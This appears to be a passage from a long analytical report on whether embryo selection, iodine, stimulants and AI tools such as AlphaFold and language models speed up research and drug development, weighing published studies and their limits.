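Gains in real clinics are smaller than the formula predicts, because it assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Some embryos have abnormal chromosomes, some do not survive freezing, and others fail to implant or end in miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients, using the best score available in 2016. A theoretical gain of about 3 points shrank to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the same share were lost today, a gain of 7.3 points would shrink to between 1 and 1.7. Younger couples with more eggs would lose less.

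Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, says in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* that most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, but weigh IQ against the risk of disease. This further reduces the gain in ability.

Only about 1% of American parents used IVF in 2016, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that this kind of selection could ever spread beyond 10% of the population. If it did reach 10% of births, and each selected child gained the full 5.5 IQ points, the generation's average would rise by 0.55 points. Labour economists typically find that one IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages, so if wages reflect output, the economy would eventually be about half a percent larger, which is roughly three months of ordinary growth.

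The effect on research could be bigger, since a small shift in the average has a much larger effect on the number of people at the extremes. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. A gain of 5.5 points would make such people three times as common among the selected children, if those children otherwise resembled everyone else. If 10% of births involved selection, the whole generation would have 21% more of them, and if 1% did, it would have 2% more. Even a 21% increase would be valuable, but the number of researchers has grown by far more than that since the 1940s without raising the growth rate.

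Gene editing looks even weaker than embryo selection as a way to raise intelligence. By the same analysis, doctors could safely make perhaps five edits to an embryo, and each helpful variant adds about 0.2 points, for a total of about one point. Many variants in a polygenic score are only near the one that affects intelligence, so the chance that a given edit does anything may be as low as 10%. Embryo selection doesn't have this problem, because a marker that is reliably inherited with the right variant predicts just as well.

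### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Much larger gains would need a technique that makes eggs and sperm from stem cells, which can turn into other kinds of cell. Its simpler use is to supply more embryos. Selecting from a hundred embryos with today's best score would give about 12 points, slightly more than the ideal figure for ten embryos. Losing some embryos would also matter less, because the second- and third-best of a hundred are nearly as good as the best.

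The more radical use is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post, quotes the procedure from the 2014 paper. Scientists would choose the highest-scoring embryos, take stem cells from them, and turn these into new eggs and sperm within six months. They would then cross these to make new embryos and repeat the process. Because the embryos don't have to grow into adults between generations, five rounds could take two and a half years. If every round added 11.5 points, five would add about 57.

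That calculation is too optimistic for later rounds, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and a score built from data on ordinary people may predict badly for embryos far outside the normal range. To avoid inbreeding, the process must either use many donors or devote some of its selection to removing harmful variants, and the resulting child may be only distantly related to the couple who raise it. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a rough guess of $1 million to $100 million for the cost, which a programme could spread over many children.

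Iterated embryo selection is still some way from human use. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Most of the progress in turning ordinary cells into eggs has been in mice and rats, with some in human cells. An undated forecast in that entry's edit history puts the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells in 2033 or 2036. One birth would not make iterated selection possible, because each round has to work reliably and errors could build up across rounds. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* expects iterated selection to take more than ten years and perhaps several decades, and warns that laboratory prototypes often never reach the clinic.

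### The wait for a generation to grow up

A child born in 2027 will begin research around 2050. If a research career lasts 40 years, children born from 2027 onwards won't make up half of all researchers until around 2070, or all of them until around 2090. If laboratories could begin iterated selection in 2036 and needed two and a half years for five rounds, the first children would be born in 2039 and start research in about 2062.

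The value of raising human ability this way therefore depends on when general AI arrives. If it arrives in the 2030s, as Christiano thinks most likely, children born from embryos selected today would still be at school. On Amodei's most likely date, they would be babies. If general AI is sixty years away, iterated selection could matter enormously, because thousands of unusually able scientists would have decades to work. Even then, ordinary selection would matter much less. In an abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom expect significant effects over 50 years, but probably not drastic ones unless eggs and sperm made from stem cells become available.

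MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, took an interest in iterated selection for that reason. It thought the technique might be one of very few ways to raise human intelligence enough to change how general AI turns out, if general AI arrives this century. But MIRI could not tell whether the change would be an improvement. Smarter people might be wiser about safety, or they might build general AI sooner, because building it is easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe.

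### What iodine did

The United States has already raised the ability of a generation with iodised salt. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, and a shortage early in pregnancy permanently damages the child's brain. Iodine was scarce in the soil and water of parts of the country, especially around the Great Lakes and in the Northwest. Companies began selling iodised salt in 1924, and it was widespread within about two years.

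Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2013), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, measured the result with military records from two world wars. Doctors examining recruits in the First World War had recorded cases of goitre, a neck swelling caused by iodine deficiency, and their records show where the deficiency was worst. The army's enlistment files from the Second World War usually left out test scores, but the army sent men with higher scores to the Air Forces. The economists compared men born just before and just after 1924, in regions with high and low rates of goitre. Men born in 1925 and 1926 in the quarter of regions with the most goitre became 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points more likely to join the Air Forces, where about 14% of all recruits went.

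Feyrer and colleagues convert this to a gain of roughly 15 IQ points for the most deficient quarter of the population, and about 3.5 points for the country. The conversion is the weak part, because it rests on a simple model of how the army chose its men. The 15-point gain corresponds to a rise of 4.1 percentage points. The bottom of the measured range would imply a gain of about 9 IQ points, and the top would imply an implausibly large one. The economists chose 15 partly because earlier studies had found a similar gap. They also estimate that the sudden supply of iodine killed at least 10,000 people by 1942, mostly older people whose thyroids overreacted to it.

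Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues find in *When It Rains It Pours* that access to iodine before birth raised income by 11%, largely through young women's work. Yet American economic growth per person stayed near its 2% trend when these children reached working age. Iodine was only one source of higher scores, since average IQ in rich countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Some of that rise may reflect familiarity with tests, and growth might have slowed had ability not risen. Still, the United States has already had larger gains in measured ability than embryo selection offers for the next few decades, and growth did not accelerate.

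A country can end iodine deficiency only once, but much of the world did so later than America. In China, the share of salt with added iodine rose from 30% in 1990 to 96% in 2000, and children born at the end of that decade are now old enough to begin research. In 2011 about 1.9 billion people still got too little iodine. Providing enough would cost far less per child than IVF, but the children would take just as long to grow up.

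### Drugs for people who are already adults

A drug that worked on adults would avoid the wait, and Bostrom's 1% gain for every scientist could arrive within a year. Students and employees already take prescription stimulants to improve their thinking. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested whether these drugs help people solve hard problems in *Not so smart?*. They gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 single doses of methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, in random order and at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

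The task was the knapsack problem. Each person saw items with different weights and values, and had to pick the most valuable combination that a bag of limited capacity could hold. No quick method always works, and the number of combinations grows very fast as items are added. This makes the task more like planning a delivery route or an experiment than like the memory and reaction tests in most earlier drug studies.

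The drugs made people try harder and do slightly worse. With methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo. They moved more items in and out of the bag, but each move gained less value. They found the best solution about half the time either way, but the average value they reached fell slightly. Their first full bag also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they searched less systematically.

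Nobody has shown that an existing drug makes healthy researchers even 1% better at research. The trial's most worrying result for research is that people whose moves were better than average with the placebo tended to be worse than average on each of the drugs, while those who were worse than average tended to be better. Scientists presumably resemble the first group. The trial was small and tested single doses on a puzzle, so it can't show what a stimulant does over months of real research. A tired scientist might still gain from staying awake. Other evidence is only mildly more encouraging. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a review of methylphenidate trials that found some benefit for memory but no significant improvement in attention or in planning and self-control.

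### The argument over selection

Professional societies have warned that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for fertility clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review of the debate. *Foretelling the Future*, another review, calls the technique experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than children. A September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, advises against routinely using the screening on its own to choose embryos. Scores work less well within families, and nobody yet knows how the screening affects a child's long-term health.

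Critics also stress that a couple can learn little from a score. Karavani and colleagues studied real families with an average of ten children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. The Infinitesimal points out that one person's results on two IQ tests differ by about 8 points on average, which is more than the expected gain from selection.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* replies that parents only need to rank embryos, which is easier than forecasting each child's intelligence, just as picking the winner of a football match is easier than predicting the exact score. This is a good answer when estimating the effect on a country, because errors cancel out over thousands of children while the average gain remains. It is less reassuring for parents who pay for one child, since their result won't be averaged with others. The demand for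 long-term evidence is also hard to meet because the children have to grow up first.

Another worry is that selecting for intelligence will also select for harmful traits. Defenders answer that variants linked to higher intelligence are mostly linked to better health too, and that clinics can score embryos for many traits at once. The case for selecting against disease is stronger than the case for selecting for ability. The Infinitesimal, though critical, accepts that choosing the lowest-risk embryo could cut the relative risk of some diseases by nearly half. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that most customers' children would gain one to four years of healthy life.

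The ethical objections are harder to settle with data. Karavani and colleagues recall the "abhorrent history" of the eugenics movement and say that most ethicists find selection for intelligence deeply troubling, although at least one prominent scholar thinks parents have a duty to choose the best child they can. Another concern is unequal access, since the price means rich couples would benefit first. Scores built mainly from people of European descent also predict less well for others. In American children, the best 2026 score kept only about two-thirds of its strength among African Americans and three-fifths among East Asian Americans. Larger studies of other populations could narrow that gap.

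Such objections also limit how much selection could speed up research, because fewer people would use it. Surveys cited on the EA Forum find low public approval of selecting for intelligence. A ban in one country might send wealthy couples to another, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten predicts, but it would keep the number of users small. Shulman and Bostrom expected that if only couples who already need IVF used selection, the public controversy would matter more than the children's higher scores.

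## Does a narrow AI tool speed up a science?

Scientists can start using a new tool long before a more able generation can grow up. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 for anyone to use, along with its predicted structures for 365,000 proteins. In the previous fifty years, structural biologists had published about 130,000 different protein structures worked out by experiment. By July 2022 AlphaFold's free database held more than 200 million predictions and covered nearly every known protein.

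AlphaFold 2 is the best available test of what narrow AI can do for a science because it does one well-defined job, predicting protein shapes, and was released almost without warning. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared research before and after the release. They also compared proteins whose shapes biologists already knew with those whose shapes were unknown before the predictions.

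### What AlphaFold can and cannot predict

A chain of 100 amino acids could fold into about 10⁴⁷ shapes. Checking them all at ten trillion per second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. AlphaFold 2 avoids this search by comparing the protein's sequence with related sequences from many species. If two amino acids tend to change together as the protein evolves, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein, and enough such pairs rule out most shapes.

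Every two years, biologists hold a contest to predict unpublished protein structures. Until 2016, the winners rarely scored above 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, which is about the score at which the judges consider a prediction as accurate as an experimental result.

AlphaFold 2's predictions leave a lot out. It usually gives one default shape, but proteins move, and many change shape when they bind to a drug or another protein. It is less accurate on floppy stretches and on proteins with few known relatives. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. Biologists also can't tell from a predicted shape what the protein does in the body or whether it matters in a disease.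 AlphaFold 3 fills some of these gaps, but the studies of AlphaFold's effects on research mostly concern AlphaFold 2.

### Experiments continued at the old rate

Hill and Stein found that researchers kept solving structures by experiment at nearly the same rate after July 2021, or if anything slightly faster, even though predictions were free. Solving a structure by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. The finding comes from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before they can publish a paper about it. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus.

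Near the end of the period, over 60% of new structures came from data that scientists had collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals published experimental structures about as often as before. Researchers also made no large shift toward the proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, a shift one would expect if they had left the easy cases to the software.

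One possible reason is habit, since tenured experts may prefer to keep doing work they spent years learning. Another is that experiments supply what the predictions leave out, such as the shape a protein takes when a drug is attached. Hill and Stein think the journals' continued interest favours the second explanation. That interest is only mild evidence, because the papers' reviewers are often structural biologists too.

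AlphaFold did make one part of the experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out its structure from the resulting pattern. The last step is quicker if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein, a shortcut called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut for just under half of the structures with no similar protein in the archive. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the period, more than half of the molecular replacements for these structures started from an AlphaFold prediction.

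The tool sped up one step and many scientists used it, yet the number of finished structures barely changed. One reason is that the tool mainly helps with the last step, so it does little for a project that fails earlier. Before a team has any X-ray pattern to interpret, it has to copy the gene, get cells to make the protein, purify it and crystallise it. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes an American programme that tried to do all this on an industrial scale between 2000 and 2017. Fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose ended up as structures in the archive.

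### More research on neglected proteins

Most biologists don't solve protein structures, but many use them. To measure AlphaFold's effect on these users, the economists Hill and Stein used a curated list of 546,646 proteins, with the papers that expert readers had linked to each one. About 8% of the proteins already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. For the other 92%, AlphaFold usually gave biologists their first good picture of the structure. Hill and Stein left out papers about structure itself and used a difference-in-differences design to compare how research on the two groups of proteins grew from 2017 to 2024.

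Before 2021, research on solved and unsolved proteins grew at similar rates. After AlphaFold, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35% to 40%. Research on what proteins do increased first, followed from about 2023 by work on how they relate to disease, how they interact and how cells produce them. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect because scientists began to study proteins they had previously neglected.

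One example comes from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory studies how sperm and eggs fuse in zebrafish. The laboratory had found an essential protein on the surface of the egg, called Bouncer, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and bind to Bouncer. The team still had to test the idea in further experiments, which supported it.

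The 16% to 25% is a relative figure, so it doesn't measure how much protein research grew in total. The solved proteins attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the unsolved ones, so the unsolved proteins accounted for only 39% to 56% of all the papers, despite being 92% of the list. The total rose by about 6% to 14%, and by 14% to 22% in 2024, if every extra paper about the unsolved proteins was additional research, but it didn't rise at all if biologists only switched from one protein to another. The true increase is probably somewhere in between, since the number of biologists did not jump in 2021. The upper figure would be a large effect for one program, but it would be a one-time rise in the amount of research rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate, unless further tools followed.

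It is also somewhat uncertain how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. By 2024 about 2% of papers on proteins cited at least one of the three main AlphaFold papers, and papers on unsolved proteins did so about 50% more often than those on solved ones. That difference is consistent with AlphaFold causing the shift, but it implies that at most 3% of the papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold, whereas a 35% rise means that about a quarter of them would not otherwise have appeared. Either most of the biologists who benefit don't cite the tool, as Hill and Stein suspect, or something else contributed. The estimated rise also falls to between 7% and 17% if a protein counts as solved whenever biologists knew the structure of a fairly similar one.

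### No clear change in early drug research

Because most drugs work by attaching to a protein, many people hoped that AlphaFold would quickly lead to new drugs. Clinical trials take too long to have shown an effect yet, so Hill and Stein looked at one of the first steps in drug discovery, in which researchers mix a protein with many small molecules to see which ones bind. They found no significant increase in these experiments on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed.

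The finding is weaker than the one about basic research. The margin of error is wide, only 1% of the proteins had any such experiments, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. A moderate increase inside companies could easily have gone undetected.

Hill and Stein doubt the explanation that structural biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins that matter for drugs. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these. A better explanation is that researchers need more than a structure to start with. They will rarely test thousands of molecules against a protein until someone has shown, in cells and animals, that the protein plays a part in a disease. With HIV, for example, biologists first showed that the virus could not reproduce without an enzyme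 called protease. They then solved its structure in 1989, and the first drug to block it reached patients in 1995, which was unusually fast. For many of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold revealed, researchers have yet to show a role in disease.

Hill goes further in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), saying that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that there is "no single task that you could fully automate" with a meaningful effect on its pace. Three years of noisy data about one task can't establish that, but they fit the economists' account of weak links. The increase in disease research on the same proteins suggests that some of the missing knowledge is coming.

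### Did structural biologists get more done?

Other studies seem to differ on how much AlphaFold helped structural biologists. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared them with life scientists in other fields. The structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations, and they published 4% more in high-impact journals. They also moved away from their earlier research topics. This suggests that AlphaFold improved their work without increasing the amount, although citations may partly reflect excitement about AI.

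The Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, reported much larger gains in November 2025. Google DeepMind supported the work, and the Lab says it kept control of the methods and editorial decisions. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, but published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers themselves saw no such increase.

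The Lab's figures describe people who chose to use AlphaFold, while Yu's describe the whole field. Ambitious, well-funded researchers may be the first to adopt a new tool and would probably have produced more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but they say they cannot rule it out and that their results are associations. Users of other recent structural biology methods had similarly large gains on several outcomes, including the number of papers.

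Even a real gain of that size could easily be hidden in Hill and Stein's nearly flat line. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the new structures in 2024. If AlphaFold caused all of a 47% increase among its users, the field would have produced only about 7% more structures than without it.

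A steady count of structures may also miss part of AlphaFold's benefit, if researchers are solving harder ones. Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold scored worse on a standard measure of quality, but the gap disappeared when they compared structures with equally sharp X-ray data. Researchers seem to have used the tool on difficult proteins that give poor data and that they might not have attempted before.

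The gains went mostly to scientists who were already doing well. Yu found that highly cited researchers were twice as likely as less-cited ones to successfully integrate AlphaFold into their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups grew. Lead authors on protein structure papers also became more experienced on average, which may mean fewer openings for young scientists.

A 2024 paper on materials science by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported a far larger divide. According to the paper, an AI tool raised the output of the top tenth of scientists in a company's laboratory by 81% and did little for the bottom third. Many people took it as the first strong evidence that AI speeds up industrial research. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper can't be used as evidence, so the claim that AI helps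 the best scientists most now has to rest on studies such as Yu's.

### New proteins or familiar ones?

It is harder to tell whether AlphaFold drew experimenters towards unknown proteins. Sun and colleagues call a project novel if it targets a group of similar proteins with no earlier structure in the archive. The share of novel projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling around the time of AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence.

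Mohnen and Gans reach almost the opposite conclusion. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, then compared well-covered proteins with poorly covered ones. The table gives their estimates of how AlphaFold changed the rate of new structures for a fully covered protein, relative to one with no usable prediction.

| Kind of experimental structure | Change |
|---|---|
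| Another structure of an already solved protein | +64% |
| A new shape of a protein | +41% |
| A protein with a biologically relevant molecule attached | +22% |
| First structure of a protein | −31% |
| First structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% |
| A fold unlike any known one | −62% |

In this account, AlphaFold led researchers to study familiar proteins in more depth. Experiments to find a protein's basic shape lost some of their value because AlphaFold could predict it, but researchers could use the predicted shape to plan experiments on how the protein moves or what it binds to. Researchers still solved some proteins' structures for the first time, but those proteins were more similar to ones already solved.

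The percentages exaggerate the effect on a typical protein, because few proteins have no usable prediction. The rate of all new structures differs by 14% between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins. The method also can't show whether the total rose, since more work on some proteins may have meant less on others. The result therefore doesn't contradict Hill and Stein's flat count.

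The conflict with Sun and colleagues is real, but the two teams make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare novelty with its own past, and their estimate assumes that it would have kept falling in a straight line, though such a decline has to level off eventually. They acknowledge that laboratories reopening after the pandemic, and other AI tools released around the same time, may have played a part. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, which removes such general changes, but the proteins AlphaFold predicts well differ from the rest in many ways. When they ran their test on the years before AlphaFold, first structures of well-covered proteins were already declining relative to those of other proteins, so the tool can't be responsible for all of the 31%. Mohnen and Gans also follow only a curated list of about 530,000 proteins, whereas Sun and colleagues include everything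 in the archive.

The evidence about the wider community is more consistent. Sun and colleagues also used a language model to identify 248,191 biomedical papers that probably used structural information. By 2025, the share of these papers that dealt with genes lacking an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its old trend. The rise was 5.2 points relative to papers that didn't use structures. This agrees with Hill and Stein, who used different data. AlphaFold probably broadened biology as a whole, though its effect on the breadth of structural biology is less clear.

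If Mohnen and Gans are right about the experimenters, the effect could slow later progress. AlphaFold learned from structures that people had already solved, and its successors will learn from those people are solving now. More data on moving and drug-bound proteins would help the successors with the problems AlphaFold 2 leaves open. But they would have fewer examples from the least explored regions, where they need them most. No laboratory has much reason to correct this, because a laboratory that solves an unusual, little-studied protein gets little of the benefit to future AI.

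### Discovery as a search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer a general account that helps explain these results. In their view, scientists at the frontier search through enormous numbers of possible combinations, such as sequences of amino acids or arrangements of atoms. Scientists cannot test them all, so AI helps them choose which to test by predicting which will work.

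They divide research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. New knowledge each year is then

Δ*A* = *ω* × *A* × *S*, with *ω* = *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ*

*A* is existing knowledge, *S* is the number of scientists, and *ω* (omega) is their productivity. The four Greek letters on the right are the scientists' productivity at each stage, in the same order.

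Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 molecules a year and one in a hundred works, which gives ten successes. A program that ranks the molecules beforehand might raise the success rate to one in ten, which would give a hundred successes from the same number of tests. That is a tenfold gain at the design stage (*γ*). But without faster testing (*δ*), even a perfect program could not produce more than 1,000 successes a year.

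AlphaFold is mainly a design aid in this scheme. It gave biologists good guesses about protein shapes, which helped them choose experiments, but it did not run the experiments or identify which proteins matter in disease. The four factors also help explain why it succeeded with protein structure, a clearly defined problem for which fifty years of experiments had produced a large archive of correct answers to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues contrast data-rich biology with parts of physics, where progress may depend on a few strange observations that no existing data explain. They assume that a person has to judge what such an anomaly means, and that this kind of judgment will remain hard for AI for about the next ten years.

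The formula predicts larger gains than the evidence supports. It multiplies the four factors, so a tenfold increase in any one of them would make all of science ten times as productive. Nothing like that happened after AlphaFold, even though predicting a structure became thousands of times cheaper than measuring it. Progress seems to depend more on the weakest stage, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process. The formula also implies that knowledge grows at the rate *ω* × *S*, so a single improvement in productivity would raise growth permanently. If ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's models, the same improvement would raise growth only temporarily.

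Where a tool helps most also affects what scientists choose to study. Sun and colleagues compare the chance of success with and without a tool, for familiar and unfamiliar problems. For example, a biologist might have a 60% chance of solving a familiar protein and a 5% chance of solving an unfamiliar one that is six times as valuable. If the familiar protein has a value of 1, it is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.6 against 0.3. If a tool raises the chances to 75% and 15%, the unfamiliar protein becomes the better choice, at 0.9 against 0.75, although it is still much more likely to fail.

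Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement helped only with familiar proteins, because it needed a similar structure to start from. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold helps most where biologists know least, but the findings of Mohnen and Gans suggest that this is not true for people who solve structures. Both can be right if AlphaFold helps different groups with different proteins. A cell biologist gains most from a prediction for a protein that nobody has studied, but a crystallographer may gain more from one that makes a complicated experiment on a well-known protein easier.

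### AI across the sciences

AlphaFold is only one tool, and an exceptionally good one. Hao and colleagues (2026) looked at AI of all kinds in 41.3 million natural science papers in a study published in *Nature*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But with the adoption of AI, the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Research that used AI moved towards the areas with the most data.

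The threefold gap doesn't measure how much AI speeds up a scientist, because people with large teams and plenty of funding are more likely to use AI and would publish more than others even without it. AlphaFold shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Its users submitted almost 50% more structures, but the field's total hardly changed. The narrowing is fairly small, but it is a more interesting result because it applies to the research as a whole, not just to the people who adopted AI.

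The papers date from 1980 to 2025, so many of them used specialised machine learning from before the era of language models. Most such tools need a lot of training data, which gives scientists who want to use them a reason to pick topics where the data already exist. AlphaFold's users didn't have this reason, because Google DeepMind had already trained the model and published its predictions for obscure proteins as well as well-known ones. This may be why AlphaFold widened the range of topics studied in biology, while AI in general narrowed the range studied across science.

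*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports more positive results for individual papers. It counts a paper as creative if it was both novel and widely cited. Among more than a million papers, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the most creative tenth. Scientists who applied existing AI tools did best at combining old knowledge in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem were better at introducing new concepts. The sample includes only papers with a ten-year citation count, so we can probably learn little from it about today's language models. These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, since many scientists can make unusual combinations within the same few popular fields.

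Competition between companies might also make research less adventurous. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI makes it easier for firms to combine ideas from distant fields, which tends to produce bigger inventions. But AI also helps their rivals, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, firms aim for bigger inventions at first, then switch to smaller and safer ones as AI takes over more of the work. Knowledge may still grow faster, because the small inventions come more often. Nobody has yet tested this theoretical result on real firms.

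Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) doubt that more papers mean more progress. As Castellacci and colleagues summarise their argument, the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, while measures of breakthroughs and of how far new work overturns old work have stayed flat. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the "production-progress gap" and expect AI to widen it, because AI makes papers easier to produce without removing whatever is holding back progress. Measures of breakthroughs are open to dispute, and so is the claim that research has become less productive. Still, their argument is a good reason not to treat a rise in publications as acceleration.

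AlphaFold doesn't fit this pattern. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but other scientists cited their new papers more and used AlphaFold's predictions to study neglected proteins. A narrow tool like this provides scientific information but doesn't help anyone write, so it gives scientists little opportunity to produce papers without substance.

### General-purpose models and the volume of papers

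Language models do help people write, and the evidence about them looks more like what Kapoor and Narayanan predict. In an analysis of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review), which Castellacci and colleagues cite, researchers who adopted language models posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. The largest increases were in the social sciences and humanities and among people whose first language isn't English. Some of this is a real benefit, since good scientists no longer have to struggle with English. But complicated prose, which used to be a sign of a good paper, is now a sign of a weaker one among papers written with language models.

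An audit of medical papers found about one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. Reviewers and readers now have to catch these errors, and that work offsets some of the time that authors saved.

Language models may not reduce scientists' workload. Castellacci and colleagues describe a model of academic work by Grafström (2025) in which AI reduces the effort spent on tasks it can automate, but increases the work that needs human judgment and adds new tasks, such as checking AI's output and complying with rules on its use. In the model, researchers probably end up working more. Competition adds to their workload because expectations rise once everyone has AI's help. This is a prediction, not a measurement, and it may not hold where scientists are under less pressure to publish.

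## Does faster discovery bring new medicines sooner?

AlphaFold has had no clear effect on early drug research, but other AI tools have made parts of it much faster. According to Santoro (2026), the drug company Insilico Medicine reports going from a biological target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, a step that traditionally takes four to six years. How much sooner patients get a medicine depends on the stages that follow.

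### From target to approval

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and refine it into a drug candidate. In the nonclinical stage, the company tests the candidate in cells and animals to find out whether people can safely take it. Phase I trials test safety and dose, usually in fewer than 100 people. Phase II trials give the drug to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it shows signs of working, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups. The company then applies for approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

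*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated how long these stages took between 2000 and 2018 and how many drugs got through each. It did not time discovery, so the table uses the 4.5 years that Insilico's chief executive gives for the traditional approach, as reported in *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs. Stages overlap, so the months run from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

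| Stage | Months | Share that moves on | Left from 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 54 | – | 1,000 |
| Nonclinical tests | 31 | 68% | 680 |
| Phase I | 17 | 60% | 409 |
| Phase II | 27 | 36% | 147 |
| Phase III | 26 | 66% | 96 |
| FDA review | 16 | 88% | 85 |

The whole process takes 171 months, or 14.3 years. Phase II eliminates the largest share of drugs because it is the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. The final figure of 8.5% may be too high, since *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* finds that only 5% of treatments tested in animals are eventually approved.

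Trials have also become slower. Sertkaya and colleagues put the time from the start of Phase I to approval at 7.2 years. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years for the decade to 2020. IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and sells health data, reports a median of 10 years for 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success*, 2026).

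### What a faster start is worth

If AI cut discovery time by two-thirds, from 54 months to 18, the whole process would take 11.3 years instead of 14.3, a saving of 21%. With IQVIA's figure of ten years for the clinical stages, the saving would be 18%.

The number of new medicines per year stays the same. If companies take 100 candidates a year into Phase I, about 12.5 will win approval, however long discovery took. Every drug arrives three years earlier, which is a one-time gain of about 38 medicines. The gain also starts late, because a candidate that reaches animal tests ahead of schedule today still needs almost ten years to reach patients.

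If discovery stays as it was but the share of drugs that pass Phase II rises from 36% to 50%, approvals rise from 12.5 to 17.4 a year, a gain of 39%, and stay there. About eight years after it first has an effect, the higher pass rate will have produced more extra medicines than faster discovery ever will. Neither change would make approvals keep growing faster.

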